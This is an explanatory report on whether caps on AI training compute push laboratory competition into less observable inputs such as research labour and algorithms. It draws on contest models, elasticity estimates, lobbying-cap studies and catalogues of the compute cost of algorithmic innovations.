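# Do compute caps push AI competition into channels that are harder to observe?

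## What does a compute cap limit, and why is compute the part regulators can see?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers measure it by counting chips or arithmetic operations. The usual unit for operations is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. A compute cap is a binding limit on compute. People who want to slow the competition to build more capable AI often propose one because the largest models need buildings full of specialised chips, which a government can find and count.

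Critics' main objection to compute caps is that if a government limits chips, companies will compete on whatever remains unrestricted, including research methods and other work that is much harder to count. Whether this is right depends on what goes into an AI model besides compute, and on how much of it an outsider can observe.

### What goes into a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: compute, data and algorithms. Data is what a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data and compute into a working model, including its architecture and training method. The paper adds talent as a secondary input because skilled people produce the other three.

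If a better training method reaches the same result with half the operations, a developer can do twice as much with its existing chips. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP today. In theory, effective compute can therefore keep growing under a compute cap as algorithms improve.

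Developers spend compute at three stages. First, they run experiments, mostly on smaller models, to find out which ideas work. They then do the final training run, which produces the model they mean to use, followed by some refinement that takes comparatively little compute. Finally, they run the trained model to produce outputs for customers or their own staff, which is called inference. "R&D compute" covers experiments, data generation and training, but not serving customers.

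The split of total compute between these stages is uncertain. Sastry and colleagues report that Google put inference at 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019 to 2021, and that Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business gave figures of 80% to 90%. Those numbers predate the chatbot boom and describe firms with huge consumer services. For their forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that 40% of AI compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and the other 60% to inference, research experiments and other uses. On either set of figures, a limit on final training runs would leave a large share of AI compute unrestricted.

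### Why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute practical to regulate. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip occupied by one user is unavailable to everyone else. It is quantifiable, because chips have measurable speeds, memory and connections. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. At the time of their paper, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

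The other inputs fare worse, as the authors' own ratings show:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These marks are judgements rather than measurements, but the low ones for algorithms are hard to dispute. Anyone who downloads a paper can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A company can keep a method secret, as the leading AI developers increasingly do, which stops rivals from copying it but also stops regulators from knowing about it.

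*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers evidence that compute contributes most of the progress among leading language models. If it contributed little, being easy to control would be a poor reason to cap it. Training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the study period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. Differences between individual developers were larger, with some needing up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

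### What an inspector can learn from chips, power and buildings

Suppose an inspector confirms that a site holds 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size of a cluster Amazon had announced when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Each H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion FLOP a second, and they assume elsewhere that training achieves 30% of the peak. The site can deliver around 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. So the inspector knows that a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole cluster for about six and a half months, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than five years.

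A site's electricity supply provides a cross-check on how many chips it can run. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips need over 25 megawatts before any allowance for cooling. A site with a 25-megawatt supply therefore cannot be running 50,000 chips. Sites this large also need permits and grid connections, and most show up in satellite images. Some could be built underground or inside other industrial plants, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

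At this point the inspector has only an upper limit. The year's 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP might have gone into one model, into 1,900 experiments of 10^23 FLOP each, or into answering customers' questions. To tell these apart, she needs the operator's records of what the machines did, which contain trade secrets and customers' private data. Even the records leave room for dispute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a developer could claim to have spread its compute over several models, or to have wasted much of it on work that never reached the final system.

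Inspecting a site does not reveal the quality of a company's algorithms. If two companies have identical chips, power bills and buildings, one may still have several times the effective compute of the other because its algorithms are better.

### Three things a cap can limit

A government could cap the number of operations in a single training run. For example, it could forbid any run above 10^26 FLOP, five times the 2 × 10^25 that Sastry and colleagues give for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Such a rule would limit the biggest model a company could train in a single run, but not the number of smaller runs.

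A cap could instead apply to hardware. Barnett's example is a limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second for each developer, equal to five H100s or sixteen of the older A100 chips. Under the same 30% assumption, this hardware would perform about 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so a developer would need more than four centuries to match the compute used to train GPT-4. Because the cap limits the chips themselves, it restricts experiments, training and inference, and an inspector can check it by counting chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss a quota on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year, and warn that it would raise prices for everyone.

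The last option is a budget for a period of time. Barnett considers an allowance of 10^21 FLOP a month, or 1.2 × 10^22 a year, for everything an actor computes. A yearly cap on R&D compute alone would exempt serving customers. This would cost the business less but be harder to check, because the regulator would have to know what each operation was for. The limit could also be a share instead of an amount. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research.

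These examples differ greatly in severity as well as in kind. A company could operate comfortably under the 10^26 limit on single runs but go out of business under the five-chip limit, so anyone making a general claim about how "compute caps" affect competition needs to state what is capped and at what level.

### Thresholds, export controls and the rules in force

Most compute figures in existing law are not caps. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers must meet extra requirements. A developer that meets them may train as large a model as it can afford. Kumar and Manning reported about 30 publicly available models above that threshold in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, whereas an effective cap at the same level would prevent developers from adding any.

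In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from 2024, gives the usual defence of such thresholds, which is that regulators use them to choose which models to test, and impose restrictions only if the tests find something dangerous. A developer may stay just below a threshold to avoid the paperwork, but it can still choose to do the paperwork and train a larger model, which a cap would prohibit.

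Export controls restrict who may obtain chips. The American rules of October 2022, updated a year later, barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, while American companies could still buy as many as they could afford. For a Chinese developer, the effect resembles a hardware cap, though one that sets no fixed number and doesn't stop all access. Sastry and colleagues describe attempts to get round the controls through smuggling, uncontrolled chips and rented cloud computing.

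No binding cap on developers' compute was in force in the United States or the European Union at the start of December 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios report, summed up the American position, after public appeals from the companies themselves, as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The accord that six technology leaders signed at the White House in September is voluntary. The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* lists its four points, which cover internal controls, unintended hacking, outside auditing and regular meetings. None of them limits compute. So nobody can observe how companies respond to a domestic cap, and the evidence has to come from theory, past research spending and cases that resemble a cap in some respects.

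### The substitution argument

The case against caps is strongest as four claims, which can be true or false independently:

1. Shift: a developer that cannot add compute puts more effort into what the cap leaves free, such as algorithms, data and heavier use of finished models.
2. Concealment: regulators can observe this new effort less well than they could observe a growing cluster.
3. Spread: the resulting methods reach other developers, including those outside the cap, and lower the compute that everyone needs.
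4. Overhang: better methods and idle hardware build up while the cap lasts, so that capability jumps when the government lifts it.

If all four claims hold, the regulator slows the part of the race it can watch, speeds up the rest, and faces a sudden leap at the end. Much of the support for these claims comes from writers who favour governing compute and worry about the weak points of that approach.

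Sastry and colleagues write that extra scrutiny of large runs could push developers towards algorithmic breakthroughs, but that the incentive to find those is already very strong. Barnett goes somewhat further, finding it plausible that strict caps would steer researchers towards innovations that take little compute to develop and suit small systems. A recent voluntary pause shows this kind of shift on a small scale. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he expected them to make up some of the delay but by no means all of it.

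*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three routes past a limit on training compute. A developer can let a model do more computation when it answers, train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or adapt an existing model through fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. As a partial remedy, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure based on a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. A developer who gets around the limit may still be visible to regulators, because large-scale inference also runs in large data centres, where an inspector can count the chips even if she cannot tell what they are running.

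*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of efficiency gains from 3 to 60 times a year, and warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and governing compute would become infeasible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* provides some support from past data, finding that the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000. Sastry and colleagues argue, however, that the most capable models will still come from the few actors with the most compute, as long as extra compute keeps improving performance.

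The two claims are also in tension, because a method must spread beyond one company to lower anyone else's costs, and once rivals have copied it, it is no longer much of a secret. Both claims can be true of different methods, or of the same method at different times, but critics cannot count the full harm of both at once.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more compute. The unit is orders of magnitude, so if a cap held training runs at 10^26 FLOP and companies had enough chips for 10^28 on the day it ended, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude. AI Impacts leaves open whether a developer that resumed larger runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up with where it would have been without the pause.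 The delay would last in the first case, but catching up would compress the postponed progress into a shorter time.

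## When does capping one input make rivals spend more on the others?

A lab that cannot buy more chips still wants to win, so it has a reason to spend the money on other inputs, such as researchers. But it also has less reason to hire researchers if they will lack the compute to test their ideas. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how well researchers can substitute for compute. A small model gives the exact condition.

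### A contest between two equal labs

Economists use the word "contest" for a competition in which every rival pays for its effort and only one wins. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize worth V. Each buys compute, K, and research labour, L, which here stands for all the work that a count of chips would miss. Together they produce research output F:

F = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a lab free to choose raises its ratio of labour to compute by about 2%. The inputs are substitutes if ρ is above 0 (σ above 1) and complements if ρ is below 0 (σ below 1). Having little of one complement makes the other less useful.

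Each lab's chance of winning is its share of the two labs' total output. Labour costs w per unit, and a lab hires until a little more labour costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. With compute stuck at the cap, the calculation goes as follows:

1. When the labs are level, a lab that raises its output by 1% raises its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 1% of V/4.
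2. Raising labour by 1% raises output by L^ρ/(K^ρ + L^ρ) per cent.
3. Raising labour by 1% costs 1% of wL, so the lab stops hiring where wL = (V/4) × L^ρ/(K^ρ + L^ρ).

Rearranging the last line gives the condition for labour under a binding cap:

L + K^ρ L^(1−ρ) = V/4w

The right-hand side doesn't change when the government cuts K. If ρ is positive, a smaller K makes K^ρ smaller, so L has to rise to keep the two sides equal. If ρ is negative, a smaller K makes K^ρ larger, so L falls. At ρ = 0, K^ρ equals 1 whatever the cap, and L doesn't change. So in this contest a compute cap increases research labour only if the elasticity of substitution exceeds 1. A bigger prize raises labour in every case but doesn't change whether the cap raises or lowers it.

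### Cutting compute to a tenth

Suppose a unit of compute costs the same as a unit of labour, and V/4w = 2. Without a cap, each lab chooses K = 1 and L = 1 and produces F = 1. The government then caps each lab's compute at 0.1. With ρ = 0.5, the condition becomes L + √0.1 × √L = 2, which gives L = 1.6. The table shows the same calculation for three values of ρ.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Labour after the cap | Output after the cap | Labour's share of spending |
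|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.60 | 0.625 | 94% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 91% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 87% |

Labour made up 50% of spending before the cap. Output falls in every row. Even where the inputs are good substitutes and each lab hires 60% more researchers, the extra people replace only part of what the lost compute contributed.

Labour's share of spending, in the last column, jumps in all three cases because the cap has removed most of the spending on compute. People arguing about caps tend to mistake this larger share for a larger amount. With ρ = −0.4, the labs employ a third fewer researchers than before, yet a critic could truthfully report that about nine tenths of the competition now takes place where inspectors aren't counting. The cap raises the hidden share at any elasticity above zero, but it raises the hidden amount only when the elasticity is above 1.

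Whether a cap conceals labs' strength, as critics worry, also depends on the elasticity of substitution. In the complements case, an inspector who sees only chips knows more about a lab's strength after the cap than before, even though labour is now 87% of the lab's budget. Before the cap, a lab with 1% more labour than its rival had 0.5% more output. After it, the same difference yields only 0.32%, because the shortage of compute holds every lab back. With ρ = 0.5, the figure instead rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, so a chip count becomes a worse guide.

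### How replaceable is compute in AI research?

Most attempts to estimate this elasticity come from the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without new hardware. If compute and research labour are complements, a large number of automated researchers would soon run short of compute for their experiments. The same elasticity applies to a cap, which takes away compute instead of adding labour.

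*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first direct estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor. It uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year, to measure how much research compute per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If labs respond strongly to the relative price, the inputs are substitutes. The estimate is σ = 2.58, well above 1.

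Another version of the estimate, using the same 27 observations, supports almost the opposite answer. It counts only experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without a matching increase in experiments.

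Both numbers are very uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most labs and years. They set it at one third of training compute throughout, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the frontier-experiments version, which controls for training compute even though the quantity it is meant to explain is a fixed fraction of training compute. It also assumes that the number of experiments a lab can run near the frontier never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

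The estimate of 2.58 dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the difference matters for a compute cap because it moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1. They also can't statistically distinguish 0.89 from 1. At best, the estimate of 2.58 describes moderate changes in compute, because it gives absurd results for extreme ones. In the contest above, it implies that two labs with no computers at all would double their research staff and produce nearly two thirds of their former output.

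Others have borrowed figures from the wider economy, commonly an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, or ρ = −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, applies this to AI. If labour and compute are complements, a fixed quantity of compute limits output however much labour is added. When the two inputs have equal weights, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ) times that quantity. At ρ = −0.4, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could make AI software improve about 6 times as fast as today. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is about 30 times.

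Forethought considers a ceiling of 6 implausibly low and gives several reasons not to read manufacturing estimates into AI:

- The manufacturing data usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while the AI debate concerns changes of many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of adding more workers. They say nothing about smarter or faster ones, who matter more in research than in a factory.
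- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, probably because firms reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips.

The note also argues against the idea that progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments at that scale, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute were both growing and could have offset the decline in near-frontier experiments.

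It is fairly clear how researchers would economise on compute. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that with abundant skilled labour they could design experiments better, run smaller ones, avoid more subtle bugs and work more on improvements that need no large experiments. They guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. If those guesses are ceilings on how much extra labour can speed up progress, they correspond to values of ρ between −1 and about −0.23.

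Forethought argues against severe compute bottlenecks, and its best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. That estimate is optimistic about what automated researchers could do with fixed hardware, but it still puts σ between 0.83 and 1, a range in which a cap does not increase research labour.

A newer figure supports the same conclusion but adds little independent evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses σ = 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He took the central value from an existing model of AI automation instead of estimating it. Similar models rely on data about ordinary capital and labour, so Forethought's objections apply here too. His "compute" covers only the inference that runs automated researchers, and he explicitly excludes experiments.

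The next table puts these elasticities through the same tenfold cut. In the last row, the cut applies to the number of near-frontier experiments.

| Source of the elasticity | σ | Labour after the cap | Output after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, all research compute | 2.58 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Whitfill and Wu, different compute prices | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Forethought, lower end of its range | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
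| American manufacturing (ρ = −0.4) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Tadepalli, central value | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only the first row supports the claim that labs would do more hidden research in absolute terms. The claim could still be true, because that row is one of only two main estimates made with data from AI labs. But that estimate is very uncertain, and critics who make this claim would be relying on it.

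The ceilings also limit how far a lab under a compute cap can replace compute with labour. If a cap cut a lab's compute to a tenth, then at ρ = −0.4 its output could never exceed 57% of the old level, however many people it hired. At ρ = −0.2 it could recover its old output, but it would need 81 times as much labour as before. Human hiring could not supply that much. Automated researchers conceivably could, but they run on chips, so a cap on hardware would limit them too.

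In the frontier-experiments version, the relevant quantity is research compute relative to the size of the largest model. If a government limited single training runs but not research compute, labs could run more near-frontier experiments as their chip stocks grew, because their largest models would have stopped growing. If research compute and researchers are complements, labs would then want more researchers. A cap on all R&D compute would not have this effect unless labs made their largest models smaller.

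### When one lab is ahead

So far we have treated the labs as identical, so each still has an even chance of winning under the cap. Real developers differ, and a cap that removes the leader's advantage can make all of them try harder.

The classic treatment, *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998), models two lobbyists who want the same government favour. The one who spends more gets it, and neither gets any money back. Suppose the favour is worth 200 to the stronger lobbyist and 100 to the weaker. Without a cap, the weaker one often stays out because the other can afford to outspend him. This lets the stronger lobbyist spend less than he otherwise would. By Che and Gale's formulas, he spends 50 on average and his rival 25, for a total of 75.

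If each lobbyist can spend at most 45, the stronger one can no longer outspend a rival who spends the maximum, so the weaker one has a real chance and both spend the full 45. Total spending rises from 75 to 90, and the stronger lobbyist's chance of winning drops from 75% to 50%. Che and Gale note that limits on individual research spending could likewise raise total spending and make an innovation arrive sooner.

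A cap can also draw in competitors who had given up. A third lobbyist who values the favour at 90 spends nothing without a cap. With a cap of 29, all three lobbyists spend 29, for a total of 87, compared with 58 if only the original two had taken part.

For AI, this possibility is more troubling than simple substitution, but it arises only under narrow conditions, when a mild cap does little except hold the leader back. With two lobbyists, total spending rises only if the cap is between 37.5 and 50. A cap between 50 and 100 leaves expected spending unchanged, and one below 37.5 reduces it. A cap of 5, a tenth of what the stronger lobbyist was spending, would bring the total down to 10.

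Later work narrows the result further. Kaplan and Wettstein showed that it depends on a rigid cap. Che and Gale (2006) restate the point in their reply, saying that a cap has no effect in that setting if lobbyists can exceed it at a gradually rising cost. Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that tightening a binding cap always lowers total contributions if the politician already prefers one side. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, concluded that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers expected spending when one doesn't know in advance how the contest will turn out. A regulator writing a rule for future competitors usually doesn't know this.

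Lobbying is also a close parallel to a cap on a visible input. American law limits donations to candidates, and donors have got round the limits by giving "soft money" to parties. Pastine and Pastine report that if the politician is indifferent between policies and a less efficient channel stays open, capping direct donations changes neither the outcome nor what lobbyists spend, because all the spending above the cap moves to the other channel. The same happens in the two-lab contest when ρ = 1, meaning the inputs replace each other perfectly. Cutting compute from 1 to 0.1 raises labour from 1 to 1.9, so total spending stays at 2. This is a reasonable model of campaign finance, since money given to a party is still money, but it fits AI less well because researchers are a much poorer replacement for chips.

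Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, model two unequal players who compete through several activities at once. Output multiplies the activities together, which corresponds to ρ = 0, so substitution has no effect and any change in the other activities comes from a change in the balance between the players. They prove that restricting one activity raises total effort in the others if and only if the restriction makes the contest more even.

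Their formulas give a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose compute and labour are equally important, and two labs pay the same for labour, but one pays only a quarter as much as its rival for compute. The lab with cheap compute wins two times out of three. Capping both labs' compute at the same level makes the contest even, and both spend 12.5% more on labour. But if the rival pays a quarter as much for labour, the contest is already even without a cap. The cap then gives the rival an advantage, and spending on labour falls by 11%. The effect of a cap therefore depends on whether the followers are behind in everything else as well as in chips.

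When the labs are equally good at using compute, a cap makes both better off in this model because it reduces spending that gave neither an advantage. In the worked example with ρ = 0, each lab's costs fall from 2 to 1.1 while its expected winnings stay the same. Yet Arbatskaya and Mialon show that each lab may gain by breaking an agreement to hold back, especially when the prize is large and the cap is tight.

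### What the two-input contest leaves out

The model assumes that labs can hire as many researchers as they like at a fixed wage, and that the cap doesn't change the value of the prize. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so if both labs want more of them, some of the extra spending will go into higher salaries. In the first table's most favourable case for the critics (ρ = 0.5), if the supply of researchers were completely fixed, wages would rise by 52% and the labs would get no additional research labour. In the same case, if the cap made the prize 34% less valuable, perhaps because the most profitable systems were no longer within reach, the labs would hire no extra researchers.

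It also assumes that labs don't copy each other's discoveries. In practice they do, which reduces the reward for the lab that funds the research and lowers costs for the lab that copies it. But copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

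Two inputs are also too few. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compute for training, for experiments and for running AI systems that help with research, and treats data as a further input. Any of these could become the bottleneck. Hiring more staff might not make up for fewer experiments, even if a lab could make up for a smaller training run by using an existing model more heavily. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote, calls for AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference. Those figures would replace the assumed one-third ratio that weakens the existing estimates.

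Finally, everything in the contest model happens at once, whereas labs build data centres over years, watch what their rivals build, and then decide how to use them. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2012), in *Dynamic Multi-Activity Contests*, found that players always spend less when they choose long-run efforts first and can see each other's choices before making short-run ones. Research also takes time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a factory, where engineers have to identify, implement and test each improvement, often over several rounds, and a larger team cannot remove the waiting. A lab that responded to a cap by hiring 60% more researchers would get the benefit gradually, and might not get much of it before a short cap ended.

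## Does algorithmic progress continue when compute is capped?

A lab that hires more researchers under a compute cap benefits only if they find better algorithms. Whether they can depends on how much compute it takes to develop a new method and how much the method helps a lab that cannot train larger models. Researchers have estimated both for language models, and the results seem to conflict. The compute used to develop past methods suggests that a cap would do little to stop algorithmic progress, but the measured gains from those methods suggest that it could slow progress a great deal.

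### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett started with two open models whose developers had published a lot of detail about their training: Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He listed 36 innovations that these models or their direct predecessors used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He left out methods they hadn't used, even widely cited ones.

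For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations (FLOP) behind every model the researchers had trained, including trial versions. He also recorded the speed of their hardware. Developing the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Eight H100s running at 30% of their peak speed could repeat all those experiments in under five hours.

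Nine of the 36 innovations (25%) used a negligible number of operations. Eight of these nine only reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so a short test is enough to show that they work. But a short test can still need a lot of chips. One test of a 2021 method for spreading a model's training across many processors used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. An inspector would have missed this work by adding up operations, but counting chips would at least have revealed the cluster.

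Barnett then found that a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

The innovations that fit are mostly the older ones. At 10^21 FLOP, the monthly allowance that Barnett uses as an example, his cost estimates again let through exactly half:

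| Date of innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number within 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | 22 | 15 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The 2024 innovation that used the least compute took 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP, and the other seven took more than 6 × 10^22 each. The hardware result doesn't cover these innovations, because the catalogue gives hardware speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations, none of them from 2024.

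Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the FLOP used to develop each algorithmic innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year over the period, and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14. Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been spending more money. If both trends last until 2028, the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow algorithmic progress, although it would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

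It is unclear how much of this growth was necessary. Researchers with bigger clusters tend to run bigger experiments, and nobody in Barnett's sample was trying to save compute because of a cap. He expects that under scarcity they would work at smaller scales and drop weak ideas sooner. A lab with little hardware could also run it for longer. In a year, eight H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which covers the total for 28 of the 36 innovations. But running longer doesn't help with methods that need hundreds of chips at once, and the innovation that used the most compute, a way of training models to predict several words ahead, would have taken the eight chips five years.

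The catalogue also leaves out a lot of compute. It covers the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, but not earlier failed attempts, the research the innovation built on, or most of the later work to confirm that it holds up in large models. It omits unpublished methods from closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also excludes post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining, where developers have been using more and more compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

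The missing experiments have only a modest effect on the result. Even if every innovation took ten times as much compute as its paper implies, a limit of 10^21 FLOP would still have allowed 14 of the 36, down from 18. The drop is small because the compute used for innovations in the catalogue ranges over more than five orders of magnitude, and many are far below the limit. The omission of closed labs and post-training is a bigger problem, because multiplying the compute estimates can't correct for it.

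Most caps under discussion are also much looser than the ones Barnett tested. The most compute-intensive innovation in his catalogue used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments, about 1/260 of a 10^26 FLOP limit on a single training run. That limit would not have stopped any of the work he lists. Even if compute use keeps growing at the same rate, the median innovation will not reach 10^26 FLOP until about 2033.

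### What the innovations are worth at different scales

A method that takes little compute to invent can still be of little use to a lab with a small compute budget, because its benefit may depend on model size. Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10^19 FLOP to reach a result that took an old one 10^20, its gain is 10. The same method may have a gain of 3 in a small model and 300 in a large one.

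Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published language models that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without individual improvements. Most improvements gained less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of network before the Transformer. Including rough allowances from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and "mixture of experts" designs, which run only part of the model at a time, brings the total to about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

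Most of the gap disappears if the gains depend on scale. The team trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that Transformers' prediction errors fell faster as compute increased. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a difference of about 77-fold. After that, the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and the Transformer's estimated advantage grew about 63% a year, so the advantage roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

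A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later, the "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow together. The next table shows how Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain at 2023 levels of compute. They measure each contribution as a share of the logarithm of the total gain, because the individual gains multiply.

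| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the scale-independent changes they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed progress. According to the paper, limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may therefore substantially slow algorithmic progress.

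A cap would have prevented less than 88% of the progress. A lab capped at 2017 levels of compute could still have switched from LSTMs to Transformers and become about 77 times more efficient, which is more than half of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The lab would have lost the part of the gain that appeared only as other labs trained larger models.

The numbers also depend on a long extrapolation, from models with a few million parameters to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The two changes still have a majority share if the measured difference between Transformers and LSTMs is 25% larger or smaller, which is somewhat reassuring. But engineers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and almost none learning to scale LSTMs, so part of the difference may come from better tuning. The reconstruction also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then Chinchilla's,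 and it stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

### A direct test at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two groups. "Compute-independent" innovations help about equally at every scale, while "compute-dependent" ones help large models but do little for small ones or make them worse. To test this division, the team trained a version of GPT-2 at two sizes, adding one method at a time, and counted the training steps each modified model needed to match the unmodified one. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

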